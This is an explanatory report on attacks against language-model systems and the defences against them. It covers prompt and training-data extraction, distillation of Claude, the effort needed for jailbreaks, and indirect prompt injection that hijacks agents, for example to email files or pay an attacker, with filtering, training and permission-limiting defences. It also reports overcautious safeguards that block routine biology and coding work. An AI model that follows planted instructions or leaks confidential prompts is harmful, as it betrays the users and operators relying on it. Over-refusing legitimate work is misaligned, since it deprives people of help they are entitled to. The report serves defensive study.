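*Training-data extraction* means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. The attacker needs no record beforehand and may obtain a phone number, a private email or pages of a book. Language models can memorise passages word for word, especially those that occur many times in the training data. They can also invent a phone number that looks just as real, so an attacker has to check the result against another source. A developer testing for extraction can check more easily, by searching the training data for a match.

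An attacker may also try to extract text that the operator supplies while the system runs, such as the bank's system prompt. The model receives this prompt in the same stream as the customer's question, so it can quote or paraphrase the prompt in an answer. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) reports that researchers have used queries to recover both prompts and the procedure by which a model picks its words. An attacker who reads the bank's prompt learns which tools the assistant has and what the bank has told it to refuse. Here too the model may make up a plausible text, and only a tester who has the original can be sure the extracted prompt is real.

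Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide that text because competitors could train on it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* reported that an unnamed AI lab had sent Claude, Anthropic's model, more than 12,000 test requests, each a different attempt to extract the hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab then used the few that had worked in a much larger campaign.

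### Copying behaviour on an industrial scale

That campaign used *distillation*, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's abilities but has different parameters, so this is copying for accuracy. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The 2026 dispute was over companies that distilled other companies' closed models without permission.

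In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million exchanges, and by September it had accused seven labs and given counts for five.

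| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

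The other two labs were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access and collect the traffic. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. If so, those customers also lost some confidentiality, since the requests included live passwords and internal company documents.

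On September 8, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA backed the accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six firms, including StepFun, which was not on Anthropic's list. They called distillation the core of these firms' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

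DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times in June either. On September 10, Stan (2026) noted in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that no company was publicly known to have rebutted the specific allegations.

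China's foreign ministry replied instead, attributing the country's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common technique, used even by US firms that distil Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). There is some support for that last point, as Fortune (2026) reported that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the example doesn't rebut the charge of fraud.

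The accusations are detailed and probably right in outline, but the public has to take much of them on trust. Anthropic traced the traffic to particular labs mainly through its own account and network records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The advisory contains at least one apparent error, since its list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. The counts also don't measure how much the labs gained from what they took. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges, so large gains are plausible, but that doesn't establish how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

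### What an operator can withhold

Precise scores reveal the most per query, and many products can do without them. The bank's chat window doesn't need to show word probabilities, and the bank can show its upload classifier's scores only to staff. A company that sells model access to developers has more reason to keep such features, because its customers may use scores to decide which cases a person should check, and they use logit bias to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop their attack and still give customers some of that control. Adding noise to the scores would also stop the attack, but it would make the scores less useful to everyone.

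Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. But this also makes it harder for honest users to check how the model reached an answer.

A distiller needs little more than a model's answers, and an operator can't withhold those from everyone because they are the product. Providers therefore try to withhold them from particular people. Anthropic can require suspicious accounts to verify their identity, which takes time and reduces privacy for some legitimate customers. NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but a wrongly suspected customer would then unknowingly pay for worse answers. Even if one provider's defenses work, a distiller can turn to other models. When Anthropic's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's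 Fable model, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's model.

The bank can leave passwords, customer data and other confidential information out of the system prompt, and write the rest assuming that a customer will one day read it. This is the easiest precaution against leaks of hidden instructions, and it has no downside for users.

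## How well do the safeguards of chat systems hold against outside testers?

A chatbot's provider usually places several safeguards between a user and forbidden output. The innermost is *trained refusal*, which means that developers train the model to decline harmful requests. The model keeps this behaviour wherever it runs, including in a bank's assistant. Around the model, the provider can add input and output filters built from *classifiers*, which here are smaller AI systems that decide whether a text is acceptable. The provider can also analyse conversations afterwards for patterns of misuse, and restrict or close accounts.

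Providers respond differently to suspicious requests. When the cybersecurity classifiers of Claude Fable 5 block a request, the user gets a notice and an older, less capable model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers high-risk. A tester whose account hasn't been flagged as high-risk may therefore face weaker safeguards than an attacker whose account has. Several layers of safeguards also protect less than one might expect if the same trick gets past all of them.

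### Hours of expert effort

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tests safeguards by agreement with the companies that build them. Its experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. By December 2025, they had found one in every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The answers they got with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

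Since every system failed, the institute compares them by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. For one model, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public, and the model then complied with 98% of harmful requests about biology. For another model, released six months later, the expert had to invent a new attack. This took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the attack worked on 89% of requests. The institute names neither model and expects a novice to need far longer.

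Other comparisons show that the improvement has been uneven. The five-hour figure for the better-defended provider comes from *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk by Davies, the head of the institute's red team.

| What differs | Less expert time | More expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Provider, for the same kind of request | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
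| Kind of request, for the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Access to the model | 20 minutes (open weights) | 5 hours (well-defended closed model) |

The institute attributes the differences between providers mostly to how much each has spent on building and testing its defences, and to which products it chooses to protect with them. Protection also depends on the kind of request, because some classifiers cover only one category of harm. Biological misuse is easier to block than many other categories because there are fewer legitimate uses that a filter might block by mistake. Anyone can download an open-weight model, cheaply remove its trained refusals and run it without filters, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people already have.

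More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. The institute compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. The scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret input that the weaker filter guarding it can't.

The 10-minute figures are probably a better guide for the bank than the seven-hour figure, because the bank is worried about false statements made in its name and leaks of customers' data. A classifier for biological weapons doesn't prevent either.

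Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric", for good reason. It depends on what the expert already knows. The 10-minute attack was quick because somebody else had already discovered it. If someone published the seven-hour attack, others could use it in minutes, until the provider blocked it. Expert time also leaves out the work done by computers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes the institute's experts using a program to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave in. An ordinary user who tried this would risk losing their account.

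The institute's experts can also have far more than black-box access. For one round of biosecurity tests, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance. It also let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off some protections so they could test the others separately. An outsider without this help would probably need longer, but a determined attacker could work for more than seven hours.

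In May 2026, The New York Times reported that the institute had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, and that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The earlier seven-hour test concerned biology, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had become weaker. The better comparison is with the 2025 model whose safeguards failed in 10 minutes on non-biological requests. It suggests that defences against cyber misuse have improved, though two tests of different systems are weak evidence.

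### A public contest

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by input and output classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got answers to all eight, but only one used a universal jailbreak.

The 3,700 hours and the institute's seven hours measure different things, so they don't show that this system was 500 times as hard to break as the one the institute tested. The seven hours are the time one expert took to succeed. The 3,700 hours are the combined time of everyone who took part, about 11 hours each, and most of that time went into attempts that failed. Another thousand people trying and failing would have made the total much higher without making the classifiers any stronger. The contest did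 test something the institute's experts can't, which is whether a large and varied crowd would think of an approach that specialists had missed.

### Prices and percentages

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures an attacker's effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it used a program to generate attacks from known techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker with the same tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

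These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. An experienced attacker learns from partial successes, and for some models such expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The tests also deliberately left out some attacks.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) compared six models in September on 1,849 prompts that people had written to get help with cyberattacks. The three work for Scale, which sells red-teaming. A language model judged the answers and counted one as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which has open weights, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. All the closed models stayed under 16%, and the best two under 1%.

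For a determined attacker the gap is probably wider, since anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. But the low figures for closed models don't mean an attacker would fail 99% of the time, because each test consisted of a single message. A real user can respond to a refusal with another attempt, or divide a job into requests that each look harmless. Oathout and colleagues advise red teams to score whole conversations for that reason. A model can also fail on fewer than 1% of a fixed list of prompts and still have a universal jailbreak that an expert could find in an afternoon.

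In OpenAI's own tests with a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models that withstood every attack FAR.AI tried. The two sets of attacks differed, but the most likely explanation is that the 59% reflects only the model's trained refusals, while FAR.AI also had to get past the classifiers. If so, the classifiers were blocking much of what the model would have answered.

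Developers also report such results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarizes the Astra system card, describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor but gives no rate.

### What survival proves

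Davies sees the rise from minutes to hours as real progress resulting from deliberate investment by companies. But each time defenders improved, the institute's team developed more sophisticated attacks, and Davies thinks the field is still a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries.

Other researchers doubt much of the evidence that defenders offer. A *static* test uses a fixed set of attacks, most of them older than the defence. Such tests overstate a defence's strength because its developers can prepare for well-known attacks. A filter trained to recognise those attacks will pass the test even if a new one would easily get past it. An *adaptive* attack is adjusted to the particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations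 of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Static tests are still useful for public comparisons, such as the jailbreak benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons, because they are cheap to repeat and test every model the same way. They are much better at exposing bad safeguards than at confirming good ones. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The $58 figure for Grok is strong evidence of weakness, because the attacks that worked will keep working until somebody fixes the safeguards. The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models applies only to attackers who use FAR.AI's methods.

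The objection therefore weakens the percentages from Scale and OpenAI more than the institute's figures in hours or the results of Anthropic's contest, in which people could change their approach whenever it failed. Expert effort is an imperfect measure, but an increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is too large to dismiss. Safeguards have improved where companies invested in them, though skilled people still get past them.

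Safeguards that take hours to break can still be valuable, because many would-be attackers lack the skill or patience to spend seven hours on a jailbreak. The AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the best models also give society time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The delay is temporary, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. An attacker can also switch to a different model, so Fable 5's safeguards protect the public only from what Fable 5 can do and poorly guarded models can't.

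### Disputes over what counts as a jailbreak

Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. Within days, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Separately, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

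Anthropic considers the Amazon bypass minor. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the *safety margin*, and it believes the bypass only let through requests within that margin. As evidence, it reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This comparison is a sensible way to judge harm, since an attacker gains little from a jailbreak if the same output can be had from other models without one. But Anthropic drew the boundary of the safety margin itself and had an obvious interest in finding the bypass minor. It also says that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

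To settle such arguments, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- For how many different tasks does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

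If the answer to the first question is "no further", the jailbreak scores 0 whatever the other answers are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same output today would score 0, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. A tester who counts every forbidden answer will therefore report many more jailbreaks than Anthropic does, even from the same transcripts.

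### Wrongly refused requests

A chatbot that refused every request would pass every jailbreak test, so a safeguard's test results mean little without the rate at which it blocks harmless requests. Anthropic published both for the classifiers in its 2025 contest. In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They added 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused, which was not a statistically significant increase, and made the system 23.7% more expensive to run. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, an increase of 0.38 percentage points would still mean about 38 more harmless requests refused for every dangerous one received.

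Later safeguards disrupted legitimate use more. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. An August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for research or drug development. In cybersecurity, Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one known technique, and the classifier led to more interruptions in routine coding and debugging.

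The system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer wrongly blocked requests than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the two are the same model with different safeguards. Paddo attributes the loss to the cybersecurity safeguards, even though the affected tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI also warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

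In cybersecurity, defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers, and most people who ask for it are developers, students and defenders. Oathout and colleagues therefore count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They write four requests on the same topic, ranging from harmless to dangerous, and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that refuses all four is reacting to the topic rather than the risk, and an attacker it refuses can ask a more permissive model.

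## What changes when the system reads outside content and uses tools?

An attacker has to use a chatbot to jailbreak it, but can attack through indirect prompt injection without using the system, because the system reads the attacker's instructions in an email, a web page or, at the bank, an invoice that a customer uploads. If the assistant carries out those instructions, security researchers call it *hijacked*.

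### Why a document can act as a command

Suppose the customer asks when the invoice is due. The model receives the question in the same stream of text as the system prompt and the invoice, and it predicts each token of its answer from all of that text. Developers can put markers around the invoice and train the model to treat the text between them as data. But the markers are also just tokens, and no part of the program stops the text between them from affecting what the model does next. The model has only learned a tendency to treat that text as data, and this tendency can fail on input unlike the training examples.

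The model can't ignore the document, because the due date is in it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a jailbreak, where the request is harmful and a refusal solves the problem. Here the customer's request is innocent, so an assistant that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious stops the attack but doesn't do what the customer asked.

The sender may never query the assistant and has to guess what it can do. They normally won't find out whether the attempt worked unless the hijacked assistant sends them something. The customer may not find out either, since most people read only the final answer, which can look ordinary even when the assistant has carried out a planted instruction.

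### The same failure with different permissions

How much a hijacking matters depends on what the assistant is able to do. The bank could build its assistant in several ways:

| What the assistant can do | What a hidden instruction could achieve |
|---|---|
| Read the invoice and answer questions | A false answer, such as a wrong due date |
| Also look up the customer's own account | The customer's balance appears in the customer's own chat, where the attacker can't see it |
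| Also send emails | The balance and transactions reach the attacker |
| Also make payments | The attacker gets the money |

The jump from the second row to the third is easy to overlook because looking up an account and sending an email are both ordinary features. The leak is possible only when the system has both features and reads a document from a stranger.

An average success rate doesn't show these differences. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an example from January 2025. CAISI staff planted five tasks for an agent, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program. The most elaborate was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send a ransom note. On average, the agent carried out the planted task 57%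 of the time. It often ran the malicious program, which alone could give an attacker control of the user's computer. It stole the files much less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing that result because a single success would do so much damage.

### What the tests found

The same evaluation shows that an agent that resists most existing attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test bed from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel agency, a workplace chat and a bank. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting hijacking. The strongest attack already in the test bed succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tested them on other office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the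 time.

The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they weren't designed for. This matters because the sender of the invoice can't see how the bank has set up its assistant. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the environment.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later and far larger test, a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan, a US security company, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools for jobs such as shopping or finance, 15 involved agents that wrote code, and 8 involved agents that operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside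 content and tried to trigger a particular harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read.

In most scenarios the agent also had to hide what had happened. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final answer gave the user any sign of it.

Every model failed at least once. Across the 37 scenarios in the two main rounds, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools (4.82%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.13%) and agents writing code (2.51%). More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, a little over half of Gemini's rate.

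The low success rates understate the risk because they count every failed draft as an attempt. Only about 60 of some 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants still hijacked it in 13 of the 37 scenarios. They hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, since participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know less. But the rates also count exploratory attempts, so they are a poor measure of how well a finished attack works. After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. These succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, followed the planted instructions in 16% of cases.

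The reruns also showed that attacks transfer mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Participants may have inflated the transfer rates by adapting attacks from one model to another during the contest, but CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws the same conclusion about direction. A bank that picks a cheaper, less robust model may therefore be exposed to attacks that others developed against stronger ones.

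Another test gave much higher rates. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes agents that do legal work, and hidden instructions hijacked the one running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 26.6% of cases, compared with 1.0% for the same model in the competition. On the legal test, the rate was about 66% for GPT-5.2 and between 9.5% and 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the software around Opus. OpenAI's open-weight OSS-120B had a lower rate than GPT-5.2, at 30.9%, but only because it could handle so little text at once that it sometimes missed the planted instructions.

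Models have improved since the competition. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a commentary on the system card for the next release, notes a further improvement. The competition's figures are therefore out of date for the strongest models, though a business may well keep using an older or cheaper one.

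*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan opened a new competition in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. If successful attacks become rarer in future contests, a smaller pool of skilled attackers may be part of the reason.

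### Thousands of findings, few techniques

In the 2025 models' competition, Dziemian and colleagues looked for successful attacks with nearly the same wording and found a group of 63, all from one participant. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each presented the situation to the agent as a simulation. A tester could honestly report this as 63 successful attacks, 21 compromised scenarios or a single technique.

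Automated red-teaming makes the problem worse, since a program can reword a successful attack thousands of times. He et al. studied what happens when developers train models on the results. They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. They collected every injection that worked and retrained each model to resist them. They then attacked the retrained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three kinds of attack that were not used in the training.

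Against the model Qwen3-4B, the program PISmith broke 68.75% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer broke 33.39%. But in the main comparison, the model trained on PISmith's larger set of successful attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The table gives the worst result among the three attacks and also includes PIPETTE, the researchers' own program.

| Model and kind of retraining | RL-Hammer's haul | PISmith's haul | PIPETTE's haul |
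|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Tasks hijacked after practice with rewards | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Tasks hijacked after copying correct actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-8B: injections collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Tasks hijacked after practice with rewards | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Tasks hijacked after copying correct actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

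The set of attacks PISmith found produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. But in two of those three, the difference is only one or two tasks, and for Llama-8B the sets were almost the same size, so they hardly test whether a larger set is worse. Only the gap between 19 and 11 is large, and with 40 tasks even that could be partly luck. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B.

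PIPETTE's set of injections was the largest, and training on it produced the most robust agent every time, so the results don't suggest that training on more injections is harmful in itself. He et al. attribute the difference to variety in the injections. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have a mechanism to encourage varied output, but it responds to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their program satisfied this mechanism by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

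To measure how varied an attack program's techniques were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned the descriptions into lists of numbers and computed a small "dictionary" of basic techniques, chosen so that combining a few entries could approximate any description. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how fully the dictionary explained injections from a separate collection. If a program keeps discovering new techniques, its score should rise as it collects more successful injections. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early. PIPETTE, which rewards the attack program for successes that its dictionary can't yet explain, reached about 0.60.

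Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement. He and colleagues don't claim to have proved that lack of variety caused the weaker defence, but it is still the most plausible explanation for why an agent trained on 7,132 working attacks fails against unfamiliar ones.

The number of successful injections in a red team's report is therefore close to meaningless on its own, since it depends mostly on how long the program ran. A more useful report groups the findings by technique and lists the harmful actions each technique led to. The groups should be based on how the attacks work, because two injections can use the same technique and share hardly any words. A technique that worked in 21 scenarios should count as one weakness with a very wide reach. Grouping also helps in judging a repair, because if the count falls from 7,000 to 50, the developer may have blocked one technique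 and left all the others open.

### Training, filtering and limiting permissions

He and colleagues also compared defences by running five fixed attacks from AgentDojo against Qwen3-4B. For each defence, they measured how often the injections succeeded and how often the agent still finished the user's task. The table shows some of the results.

| Defence | Injections that succeeded | User's task finished, under attack | User's task finished, no attack |
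|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Markers around outside text (Spotlighting) | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Filter (PromptGuard) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| Filter (PIGuard) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| Restricted permissions (CaMeL) | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| Training (PIPETTE) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

*Training* gave the best results, but PIPETTE is the researchers' own method, and its practice tasks came from an extension of AgentDojo that shares some of AgentDojo's tools. The more demanding test used programs that rewrote an injection up to about 250 times for each task. Against Qwen3.6-27B, the better of the two programs succeeded on 70% of tasks before training and 5% afterwards. Against GPT-OSS-20B, its success rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. Training made hijacking much less likely but did not rule it out, and attackers with more attempts or a stronger model to write their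 injections might do better.

Training can also make an agent overcautious. When He and colleagues retrained Llama-8B on the attacks RL-Hammer had found, by having it copy correct actions, the share of ordinary tasks it finished with no attacker involved fell from 40% to 15%. PIPETTE avoided this loss by combining two methods. It taught the agent to check, before each action, whether the action served the user's request, and it gave higher rewards to tokens that the agent was more likely to produce when told to ignore the injection than when told to obey it. With the checks alone, Qwen3-4B still finished slightly fewer ordinary tasks than before training; adding the token rewards removed the loss. If the bank rents a closed model, it probably can't do any of this training itself and can only choose a model whose developer has done it well.

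*Filtering* is easier to add, because a filter sits outside the model. It examines each document and holds back those that seem to contain instructions. In the table, PromptGuard stopped most of the injections, but the agent under attack finished only about a quarter of its tasks, down from 44.5% with no defence, because the filter threw away the whole document, including the parts the user needed. An attacker who puts an injection in an invoice can therefore stop the assistant from reading it, even if the attacker can't steal anything. How well filters work also depends heavily on which attacks their developers expected. PIGuard let more injections through on a second test bed than on AgentDojo. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) observe in *PIArena* that many defences that first seemed effective later proved much less robust on varied data and attacks.

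*Limiting permissions* restricts what the model can do after someone hijacks it, on the assumption that someone eventually will. The simplest version is the look-up tool that takes the customer's identity from the login. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, lists a similar principle among the measures organisations have begun to apply to agents. Security specialists call this principle *least privilege*, which means giving each component only the access its job requires.

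CaMeL is a more elaborate version. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan that fixes which tools the system will use. A second model reads the outside content but has no tools. Instructions hidden in an invoice reach only the second model, so they can't add an email or a payment to the plan. They can still corrupt the information the plan relies on. If the customer asks the assistant to pay the invoice, the plan will include the payment, but the account number will come from the attacker's document.

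This design makes an agent less flexible because it fixes the plan in advance, and some tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do next. On Qwen3-4B, CaMeL reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 61.9% to 57.7%, though it caused no loss on Llama-8B. He et al. tested CaMeL only with fixed attacks, so its 1.7% is not comparable with the results of the 250-attempt searches.

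For the bank, limited permissions are the best of the three to start with. Training and filtering reduce the chance that a given injection works, but an attacker can respond by sending more invoices. A limit in the look-up tool holds no matter how persuasive the document is. The bank can also test the limit without hijacking the model, by asking the tool for someone else's account and confirming that nothing comes back. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend restricting agents and separating untrusted content from the decisions about what to do, because attacks transferred so widely between models. In the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, however, work on attacks outnumbered work on defences by 3.9 to 1, and the open problems they identify are mainly about containing the damage.

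However, permission settings can't prevent a false summary. The assistant has to be able to read the invoice and tell the customer what it found, and those abilities are enough for a hidden instruction to change the due date in the answer. To prevent this, the bank has to rely on the model's training, filters, and customers who check the invoice themselves before they pay.

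## Do real attackers behave like the attackers in research papers?

The attacker in a typical paper attacks one model, has a fixed limit on queries, and succeeds when the model gives the wrong answer. A criminal who wants money from a bank doesn't have to follow these rules. They can ignore the model and steal an employee's password, or try a crude attack on a hundred banks and steal from the one where it works.

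### The evidence for guesswork

In July 2022, academics and people from industry met at Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss machine learning security. Several of those from industry said that "real attackers guess." To check this, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, for their paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

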